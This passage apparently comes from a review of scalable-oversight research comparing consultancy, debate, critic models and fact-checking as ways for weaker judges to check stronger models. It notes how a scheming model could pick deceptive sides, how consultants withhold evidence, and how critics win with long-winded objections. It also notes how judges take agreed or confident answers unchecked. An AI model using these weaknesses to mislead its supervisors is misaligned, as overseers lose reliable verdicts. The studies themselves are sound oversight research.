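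One commenter replied that open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate, since otherwise only consultancy benefits from the model's choice of side. Another worried about a scheming model, one that deliberately works against its supervisors. If a schemer can choose its side, it will always argue for the falsehood on questions where the judge finds the falsehood more convincing. With a coin toss, it has to argue for the truth half the time. *Open consultancy* concedes this advantage of the coin toss, but Roger notes that anyone who knew which questions these were would do better to decide them at random. In practice, a judge will seldom know which questions they are.

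A coin toss lets researchers measure false acceptance as precisely as false rejection, whereas Recchia and colleagues had only 12 wrong answers. But Recchia and colleagues wanted to study how people behave when they know that the adviser is usually right, and a design based on a coin toss cannot show this.

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy with language models as judges. The judges were as easily convinced when the consultant chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Their approval therefore did not indicate whether an answer was right, so training on it could reinforce the consultant's mistakes.

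The choice of measure can also bias the comparison. *When does debate help a weak judge?* uses open consultancy as its baseline. One reader objected that consultancy makes judges accept more answers, and that F1 scores favour judges who accept and reject about equally often. For example, if half the answers are right and two judges guess at random, a judge who accepts half the answers gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90 per cent gets 0.40.

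When Recchia and colleagues published their results in March 2026, they knew of no public test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the consultant was a frontier model. Their consultant was also easier to beat than the one Roger had in mind, which would have been trained to be as convincing as possible.

### Evidence without a verdict

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment saw the model's verdict before they started their research. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do better when they see only part of a model's work. They asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

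Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 88 per cent of the time and individual people 75 per cent. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. It was right on only 60 per cent of these, and people did better without it. Of the ten separate groups, averaging about 70 people each, one worked without help and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output.

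People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were right 86 per cent of the time when the assistant was right, compared with 71 per cent for people without help. When the assistant was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, which Jain and colleagues call *over-reliance*. This happened even though the interface warned them that the assistant could be wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning had a similar effect, while a verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy.

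Another group saw only the search results and the selected quotations. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, they were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent without help, so the evidence did not detectably reduce their accuracy. This was the only kind of assistance that significantly improved accuracy overall.

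A person can assess a quotation without trusting the assistant's conclusion, much as the QuALITY participants did when they asked for passages from the story. Jain and colleagues classified cases by whether the final verdict was wrong, but they acknowledge that the evidence behind a wrong verdict may still have been good, which complicates their measure of over-reliance. People who saw two opposing sets of arguments did not over-rely on the assistant either, but they did not benefit when it was right, perhaps because they ignored the long text.

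The benefit disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of participants, accuracy without help rose from 75 to 83 per cent over the full set of sentences. Evidence alone no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made people less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore be useless or harmful to them once they have practised.

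Jain and colleagues also tried using the assistant's verdict when its confidence was high and a majority vote of people with access to the evidence when it was low. This method was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the assistant alone. Some of these people had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the gain.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the idea on a wider range of tasks and found a much smaller gain. Combining human and AI judgments added only 0.4 percentage points to the accuracy of the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between their judgments could add no more than 8.9 points. A larger gain would require helping people catch mistakes they miss on their own.

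## Does hearing an opposing debater reduce wrong acceptances?

In a debate, each model has a reason to point out mistakes in the other's case that the judge might miss. In the first tests of whether this helps human judges, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In a one-turn debate, the judge reads two competing cases but no rebuttals.

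*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes a more successful test from 2023, with longer debates and practised debaters. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges, including 12 from New York University's debating team and six from the research team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Most readers had answered these questions wrongly after 45 seconds with the story, but every reader with unlimited time had answered them correctly. Speeches were limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Judges gave a probability for each answer after every round. They could also question the debaters and decide when to end the debate.

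Michael and colleagues compared debates with assigned consultancies, in which the consultant had twice as much space per speech as each debater. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. They estimate that even a perfect judge would have reached about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

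Hearing an opposing debater reduced wrong acceptances by more than these averages suggest. Consultants who had to defend a wrong answer convinced the judge 40 per cent of the time. In a debate, one debater always defends the wrong answer, and that debater won only 16 per cent of the time. If half the consultants defended a right answer, judges must have accepted about 88 per cent of those answers, compared with 84 per cent in debates, so hearing an opponent increased false rejections by only about four points.

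The experiment was fairly small, and the difference in accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy four months after the debates began, and the group of debaters changed over time, so the two protocols had slightly different participants.

Judges received a score for each session:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

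A judge who gives each answer a 50 per cent chance and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies with human consultants. The judges in these consultancies were right 74 per cent of the time, but their score would have been about −1 even without the penalty for length, because the scoring rule penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### Where the judges went wrong

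Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of each mistaken verdict, and some verdicts had several. In 46 per cent of the mistaken debates, the debater defending the right answer did not use important evidence from the story. In 38 per cent, that debater made a clear argument but the judge missed it. In a third, the judge stopped after the first round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could correct the judge's latest reasoning. In just over half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge never got the key passage from the consultant, who had good reason to withhold it.

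Michael and colleagues infer that more skill should make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, because a better debater would find evidence the students overlooked, while a better consultant would hide it more skilfully. But the debater defending the wrong answer would improve too, and might discover deceptions the students never thought of. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters debated badly.

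The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78 per cent of its debates and 80 per cent of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, often repeated quotations, and engaged poorly with its opponent's arguments. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it defended a right one. Judges already rejected most of the consultant's wrong answers, so an opponent could prevent few wrong acceptances.

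### Debates between models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found clear gains on the same kind of reading test with models as debaters. In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. A tool compared each quotation with the story and labelled it verified or unverified. Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit.

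The judges were language models and 21 people. The researchers chose the 21 from a group of 30 based on how often they agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts, without checking those verdicts against the correct answers.

The table combines the results of both experiments. Michael and colleagues had no separate group that answered without help, but their judges almost always started close to 50 per cent.

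| Debaters | Judges | No help | Assigned consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

These scores come from models several generations old, so they don't show how accurate a judge would be today. The differences between protocols are more likely to hold for newer models.

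The model judges did hardly better with a consultant than with no help. Half the consultants defended wrong answers, so an accuracy of 54 per cent means that the judges accepted right answers only eight percentage points more often than wrong ones. If they had believed the consultant nine times in ten, for example, they would have accepted about 94 per cent of the right answers and 86 per cent of the wrong ones. Much of debate's 22-point gain would then reflect how credulous the judges were in consultancy.

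The human judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they too made about half as many mistakes in debates as in consultancies. Letting them question the debaters did not change their accuracy. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate to whatever is still unclear.

The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Discarding every verdict with a confidence below 75 per cent left 65 per cent of the questions, and the judges were right on 94 per cent of those. A supervisor who could leave the other questions undecided would have accepted far fewer wrong answers. Confidence was a less reliable guide for Michael and colleagues' judges, who were right in only 88 per cent of the debates in which they were at least 95 per cent confident.

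### Why does a hidden story favour debate?

Suppose a judge must decide whether a pilot in a story turned back because he ran short of fuel or because he received a warning. One debater argues for the fuel shortage. The other quotes a sentence in which the pilot notices that his tanks are full. Any reader can see what this sentence implies, so the judge needed help only to find it among thousands of others. The employee reviewing the delivery company's route program already has every line of it and instead needs help understanding why a line is wrong.

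Kenton and colleagues' results support this distinction. They tested judges on three tasks in which the judge normally can't see the source article. Every judge model, even a weak one, did best when it read the article itself instead of relying on stronger models' arguments. The debaters mostly supplied evidence that the judge could have used without them.

An opponent also helps unusually much when the text is hidden, because a lone consultant controls what the judge sees. Michael and colleagues' human consultants revealed an average of 5.8 per cent of the story, compared with 3.5 per cent in debates, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. Everything those judges read had been selected by someone who might be defending the wrong answer, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote passages that the other side left out. When the judge can see the whole text, an opponent has no hidden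 passages to reveal but can still point out something the judge overlooked.

Both experiments also guaranteed that the evidence was genuine. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story and the judge could not tell which was real. The quotation tool therefore does part of the judge's checking. Khan and colleagues suggest that simulators might play a similar role in debates about mathematics, as might experimental data in debates about physics. These would settle some factual disputes, but the judge would still have to work out what the results implied.

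A judge without the story also sets a low baseline, because it can do little more than guess. A judge that can see the whole problem may already have a good idea of the answer, so arguments have to improve on that judgment and can also make it worse.

### Nine tasks, with and without hidden text

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiment is the broadest of these comparisons, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three of the tasks hid an article from the judge. Five more used only text, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and let the judge see everything the debaters saw. The ninth used images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, except on the image task, which only Pro 1.5 could judge.

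On tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat both assigned consultancy and direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which did no better with a debate than without help. On the five tasks without hidden text, debate again beat consultancy, but whether it beat direct answering depended on the judge.

| Judge | Effect of debate compared with direct answering, without hidden text |
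|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | more accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 because they think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. That leaves one small gain and one unclear result, which is little evidence that the arguments helped judges reason. Kenton and colleagues suggest the judges may have been at a disadvantage, because developers train language models to answer questions directly and seldom train them to judge debates. They propose training judges for the task before drawing firm conclusions.

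Debate's advantage over consultancy is also less impressive than it looks. Assigned consultancy can leave a judge worse off than no advice at all, since half of the advice supports a wrong answer. Compared with answering directly, judges on the image task were significantly less accurate with a consultant, and debate made no significant difference. Adding an opponent removed the loss of accuracy caused by hearing a single advocate, but a developer could also have avoided that loss by letting judges answer without an advocate.

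Human judges may benefit more. In a 2026 test without hidden text, Carro and colleagues found that debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy on little-known scientific topics from 41 to 58 per cent. With consultancy, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent. However, the people who read debates happened to start with more wrong opinions, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was only nine points higher than that of people who had a consultant.

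### Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

Developers can measure how often a debater wins without knowing the right answer, so they could make models better at winning debates on questions that no person can answer. This would be useful if winning depended on being right, but dangerous otherwise. Khan and colleagues tested for this link by rating debaters with the Elo system used in chess.

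expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

The researchers built 20 debaters from four models by varying how many drafts each wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. They gave each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64 per cent of their debates. Debaters were more persuasive when defending right answers, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and judges were more accurate when the debater had a higher rating.

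For consultants, by contrast, choosing the most persuasive of several drafts lowered the judge's accuracy and helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful and honest are initially poor at arguing for false answers, so extra drafts improve those arguments more. Because a coin toss decides whether the consultant defends the right or wrong answer, a consultant that always won would leave the judge with 50 per cent accuracy.

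Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of the same trend for debaters. They compared five debaters, using only opening speeches. On tasks with articles hidden from the judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On text tasks without hidden articles, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied little. The judge could see the whole question in those tasks, so it depended less on the debaters. In a separate comparison, picking the best of four drafts seemed to raise a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. This is mildly discouraging for training, because picking drafts that win is a rough substitute for training a model to win.

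These experiments changed which models debated, or which of their drafts the judge read, without training the models on the verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models on verdicts in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. On a reading task, they too found that judges became more accurate with better debaters but not with better consultants.

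Improving the judge may do more than improving the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), researchers ran debates on TruthfulQA, a question set that tests whether models answer truthfully. Success depended on the judge's general ability, and more capable debaters made no noticeable difference. The researchers found this encouraging because it suggests that a good enough judge could cope with extremely persuasive debaters. But a more capable judge may simply know more of the answers, so this does not show that it understood the arguments better.

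### When the model chooses its own side

In practice, a model would normally defend the answer it thinks is right. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the model's own choice and the other must oppose it. The model chose correctly on 88 per cent of the questions with hidden articles, 84 per cent of the other text questions and 71 per cent of the questions with images.

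Judges were much less likely to accept the model's wrong answers when an opponent argued against those answers, but they also rejected more of its right answers. On the tasks with hidden articles, judges were more accurate overall under open consultancy, even though they accepted more wrong answers. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both protocols, and the weaker judges were more accurate with a consultant.

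This happens because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. When 84 of every 100 answers are right, each percentage point added to the false rejection rate loses 0.84 correct verdicts, while each point taken off the false acceptance rate gains only 0.16. An opponent therefore improves accuracy only if it lowers the false acceptance rate by more than five points for every point it adds to the false rejection rate. When 88 of every 100 answers are right, it has to lower the rate by more than seven. A developer who uses verdicts as rewards might still choose debate to avoid reinforcing the model's mistakes, which Kenton and colleagues consider debate's most important advantage.

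As they did for open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues selected these debates from those with assigned sides, so the opponent always had to disagree with the model's answer, even when it was right. They suggest letting both debaters choose freely and possibly agree, which could lead judges to reject fewer right answers.

### When does an opponent add nothing?

The two-option tests give an opponent a large advantage that it may not have elsewhere. If one debater has the wrong answer, the other automatically has the right one, so the opponent doesn't have to find it and the judge never has to choose between two wrong answers.

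Elasky and Nakasako let models choose their own positions on coding and reasoning problems, so both debaters could be wrong. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the debaters' answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as either protocol. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate made them more likely to do so. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, however, choosing the best of four speeches helped debate more than consultancy.

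An opponent also needs to be better than the judge at finding faults, not just more persuasive. In Elasky and colleagues' later experiments with proposers and critics, the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked its claims.

It is less clear how much judges gain from hearing the debaters answer each other. Irving and colleagues' proposal relies on an exchange in which each reply narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it. But Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between one-round and three-round debates. In one round, the judge hears a case for each answer but no replies, so most of the benefit may have come from hearing the second case. The debaters had not been trained to debate, however, and may have used the later rounds poorly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that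 extra rounds helped during training when the judge was weak.

These debates were also free-form, a format that Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Khan and colleagues point out that the original proposal has a stricter form, in which the judge needs to assess only one part of the argument to decide the whole debate. In their own experiments, the judge read the full transcript and had to decide which of its many claims mattered. If neither debater narrows the dispute to something the judge can assess, the judge has two difficult arguments to evaluate instead of one.

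## When do judges check an argument instead of taking it on trust?

A critic can save the judge from weighing two long arguments by pointing to a single fault. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this kind of help by asking people to find faults in summaries of stories and articles. Some of the summaries contained a subtle flaw that their writers had planted. People who saw eight criticisms written by a model found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people without help. The summary writers judged 71 per cent of the criticisms from people with help to be valid, and 73 per cent of those from people without it, so the model's help did not noticeably increase the share of bad criticisms.

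Later critic models reviewed computer programs, where they also invented faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Their critic model caught more of these bugs than paid reviewers, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. Longer critiques covered more of the serious problems but also contained more invented ones. Reviewers who started from the model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that did not exist. They often deleted some of the model's comments, so they did not simply accept whatever it wrote.

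One alleged error also seems easier for a model to assess than a whole solution. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested gpt-oss-120b on both tasks in research-level mathematics. Its AUC was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged whether a particular proposed error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Some of the proposed errors may have been easy to dismiss, which would exaggerate the difference. But searching for errors and then checking each one also helped the model judge whole solutions. When at most 5 per cent of right solutions could be rejected, the model rejected 58 per cent of wrong solutions this way, compared with 36 per cent when it voted repeatedly on the whole solution.

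A judge sometimes has a reason to take a critique on trust. Saunders and colleagues found that models could often tell that an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and they found no clear sign that this gap shrinks as models get larger. A critic's verdict may therefore contain information that its explanation lacks, and a judge can use that information only by trusting the verdict.

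### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues studied what judges do with criticism when they can already see the whole problem. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer only if every cell matched.

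The same stronger model served as proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family was the judge. The critic first gave its verdict on the solution and its reasons. Both debaters then made two rounds of speeches, without seeing each other's speech from the current round. The baseline was open consultancy.

The table gives macro-F1 scores. The critic's score measures how well its own agreement or disagreement matched the ground truth, and is calculated from the error shares that Elasky and colleagues report. Numbers such as 122B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

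| Debater and judge | Task | Judge sees solution only | Critic | Judge in consultancy | Judge in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
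| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 for three pairs (the larger Qwen pair, Gemini and Opus) and made no significant difference for the other two. The larger Qwen pair's gain shrank to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Accuracy also rose by 7 to 11 points for the three pairs that benefited, so the gains do not depend on using macro-F1.

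Debate helped mostly by reducing false acceptances. As a share of all verdicts, these fell by 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.0 for Gemini and 9.2 for Opus, while false rejections changed by less than 3 points. The fall is larger as a share of wrong answers. About a quarter of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and its judge accepted roughly 61 per cent of those after a consultancy and still accepted about 33 per cent after a debate with a good critic.

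For Opus, the result depends on the baseline. When the Opus judge saw only the solution, 21 per cent of its verdicts were false rejections. Adding the critic's opening statement cut this to less than 1 per cent, while false acceptances rose slightly, from 16 to 19 per cent of verdicts. In this comparison, the critic helped mainly by making the judge less likely to reject correct solutions.

### A better critic, and a judge who uses the criticism

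Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help: the critic must classify solutions better than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must verify the critic's objections. Both conditions held for the three pairs that benefited, and neither held for the other two.

The table shows that in the three pairs that benefited, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than the judge did when it saw only the solution. The smaller Qwen critic was less than a point better than its judge, and the gpt-oss critic was worse than its judge. In all five pairs, the debater was better at assessing solutions than at writing them, so that alone is not enough for a pair to benefit.

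In a further test, Elasky and colleagues kept the debates the same but replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model that had written the speeches. The score after a consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score after a debate stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 3. This fits the idea that a critic helps less when the judge can find the faults itself, and it suggests that a developer might gain almost as much from a better judge as from a critic.

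Wherever debate helped, the judge's score ended up within about 3 points of the critic's. The judge could have verified the critic's objections or simply copied its verdict, so these scores aren't evidence that it checked anything.

### Looking for checks in the transcripts

To find out whether judges checked arguments or took them on trust, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' written reasoning and answer a questionnaire about each verdict. A verdict counted as *verification* if the judge did some of its own work, such as tracing a program on an example, constructing a counterexample or rederiving the puzzle's rule. It counted as a *shortcut* if the judge only restated a debater's claim or noted that the debaters agreed. The review covered every puzzle verdict. For code, it used a sample of about 20 problems for each kind of right or wrong verdict by the larger Qwen judge,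 and compared all three judges on those problems.

The table shows the share of correct verdicts that involved verification.

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

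The two judges that gained nothing from debate did less checking when a critic was present, apparently because they relied on the critic instead. No human checked the coding, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall from 82 to 31 per cent is too large to be explained by a reviewer that was slightly too strict or too lenient.

Two of the transcripts show the difference. In one problem, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, whose branch sizes added up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is five, but the proposer's program refused only totals below three. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found they worked and accepted the program. When the critic argued that the lower limit was too low, the judge derived the correct limit itself, tried a case neither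 debater had run and rejected the program.

In a debate between gpt-oss models, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when it should have printed 1. The critic pointed to this input in its last speech but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table of test cases in which a special rule made the program handle zero correctly. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence.

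That table looked like a check, and many mistaken verdicts included something similar. Nearly all the false acceptances on the puzzles came from judges who adopted the proposer's rule and tested the answer against it instead of against the original examples. One judge confirmed row by row that an answer followed the pattern its consultant had described, but never noticed that one of the puzzle's own examples contradicted the pattern. Judges usually reasoned at length in false rejections too, arguing their way to a fault that did not exist.

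Telling a judge to check an argument can backfire. The original instructions told the judge to trace the program itself and distrust the proposer's defence. In one debate where both debaters correctly said that a program worked, the larger Qwen judge invented a bug that a line of the program prevented. Removing these instructions raised this judge's score in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77, which halved debate's advantage over consultancy. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, although badly formatted verdicts may have caused some of that drop.

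In June 2026, the same team published figures on how judges performed when the critic was wrong. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's better classification, with the judge mostly accepting it unchecked. That is hard to reconcile with verification rates above 90 per cent, unless much of the visible checking had little effect on the verdict. The gap in recall isn't conclusive evidence of unchecked acceptance, because a critic is more likely to be wrong on hard questions, where the judge would struggle anyway. The judge also didn't always copy the critic, or its recall would have been zero when the critic was wrong.

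### Why was one critique enough?

In the three pairs that benefited, a single opening critique helped as much as a full debate. Judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether or not they saw the later speeches. For the smaller Qwen pair, the later speeches moved 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but the judge became no more accurate.

The opening statement already contained the critic's verdict and the tests behind it, so the judge could immediately check any real fault the critic had found. If the critic had not found one, further speeches added little. Critics did not always correct mistakes that proposers pointed out. One critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updated a counter, then repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission.

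A single critique is also cheaper. For the larger Qwen pair, it cost about 2 cents per problem, including the judge's verdict, compared with 6 cents for a full debate. Spending the money on a second independent consultant instead did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one less accurate.

The debaters had no training in debate, as in Kenton and colleagues' comparison of one-round and three-round debates. But training can cause problems too. In preliminary experiments by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, for example, critics with no word limit soon learned to win by making long-winded objections.

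### Can five pairs of models establish the conditions?

Elasky and colleagues present the two conditions as a hypothesis. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability could explain both the good critics and the careful judges. The conditions also held or failed together in every pair, so nobody has yet seen what happens when a good critic faces a judge who does not check, or when a careful judge hears a critic no better than itself. The results also differed between tasks, since both puzzle pairs benefited but only one of the three code pairs did. Elasky and colleagues still suggest measuring both conditions on a small sample of answers before relying on debate.

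The team's June 2026 update added more than 700 competition mathematics problems for three of the pairs.

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Debate significantly beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss, although gpt-oss had gained nothing from debate on code. The same pair of models can therefore benefit from debate on one task and not on another. But all three judges did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone, and only the larger Qwen judge did better with debate than with the solution alone. For gpt-oss, debate only avoided the harm that consultancy did.

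Mathematics is also an awkward way to test whether judges check arguments. Elasky and colleagues originally left it out because the ground truth covers only the final answer. In one trial debate, the critic approved the key step of a solution without verifying it, and the final answer happened to be right, so a judge who accepted the solution would get full credit whether or not they had checked it.

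Ground truth can also be wrong. In the team's earlier work on a coding test called BigCodeBench, debate appeared to raise the false acceptance rate to 90 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a judge who saw only the solution. The team traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, which meant that some of the programs judges were marked down for accepting were correct. An automated review later found at least one such problem in 57 per cent of the tasks.

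### When a few fact checks make things worse

A judge might do better if it could look up some of the disputed facts. An experiment from April 2026 tested this with invented worlds, so the judge could not already know the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, along with 106 questions that each required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge could not read the description, but it could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the same model, whether the text supported a statement, and the fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

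The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, three on each question.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The 70B judge made more than four times as many mistakes with one or two checks as with none. With 20 checks, it made no mistakes in 39 debates. The increase for the 8B judge is less certain because it is smaller relative to that judge's error rate and because the three debates on each question are not independent.

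The researcher read the debates that the judge got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes. One was that the fact-checker wrongly contradicted the honest debater, which happened in about 60 per cent of these cases for the 70B judge. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but did not say whether it was disputed, and the fact-checker answered "no", which damaged an essentially true case. A more reliable fact-checker, or one that could explain its answers, might have prevented many of these errors.

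The other cause was that the judge checked true but irrelevant statements by the dishonest debater and concluded from their truth that this debater had the better argument. This accounted for about 80 per cent of the 8B judge's new mistakes, and it would remain even with a perfect fact-checker. To check an argument properly, a judge has to pick a statement whose truth would settle the dispute, which already requires understanding how the argument works.

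Checks could do little to help the 70B judge in this design, because it was right 98 per cent of the time without them. The dishonest debaters may have argued badly, or their answers may have sounded implausible from the start. With more convincing dishonest debaters, the same checks might have prevented more errors than they caused.

A protocol can stop a judge from reading too much into a check by specifying when to accept a claim. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, acceptance depends only on the checks that a claim has passed, so a persuasive argument from the model cannot make up for a failed check. Each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. Someone still has to design checks that bear on the claim.

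### Leaving the models to agree

If weak judges handle disputes badly, another option is to have the models settle their disagreements before the judge decides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) presents a protocol for this. Two models that have given different answers look for the point their disagreement depends on. At each of up to five turns, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's, and they stop once they agree. The judge then reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

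Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker models. On average, they were right 20 per cent of the time without help, 49 per cent after a debate, 57 per cent after reading two independent consultants and 62 per cent after disagreement resolution.

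Disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges most. In one set of comparisons that added GPT-4 as a judge, the method beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each test but trailed it by about 3 points for the two stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments that weaker judges cannot follow.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, seems to have deferred to the models when they agreed, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as verifying their agreement. It accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, and its accuracy implies that more than 200 of those answers were wrong. In these cases, which the researchers call *agreement traps*, the model with the right answer had given it up. The judge's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the two models settled on the right answer.

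They did this only moderately well. The better model in each pair had been right on about 65 per cent of the questions at the start, so a judge who always chose the better model's answer would have scored slightly more than 62 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model started out right about half the time, so always choosing the same model would score about 50 per cent. Disagreement resolution averaged 59 per cent in that version, which suggests that the discussions favoured the truth somewhat.

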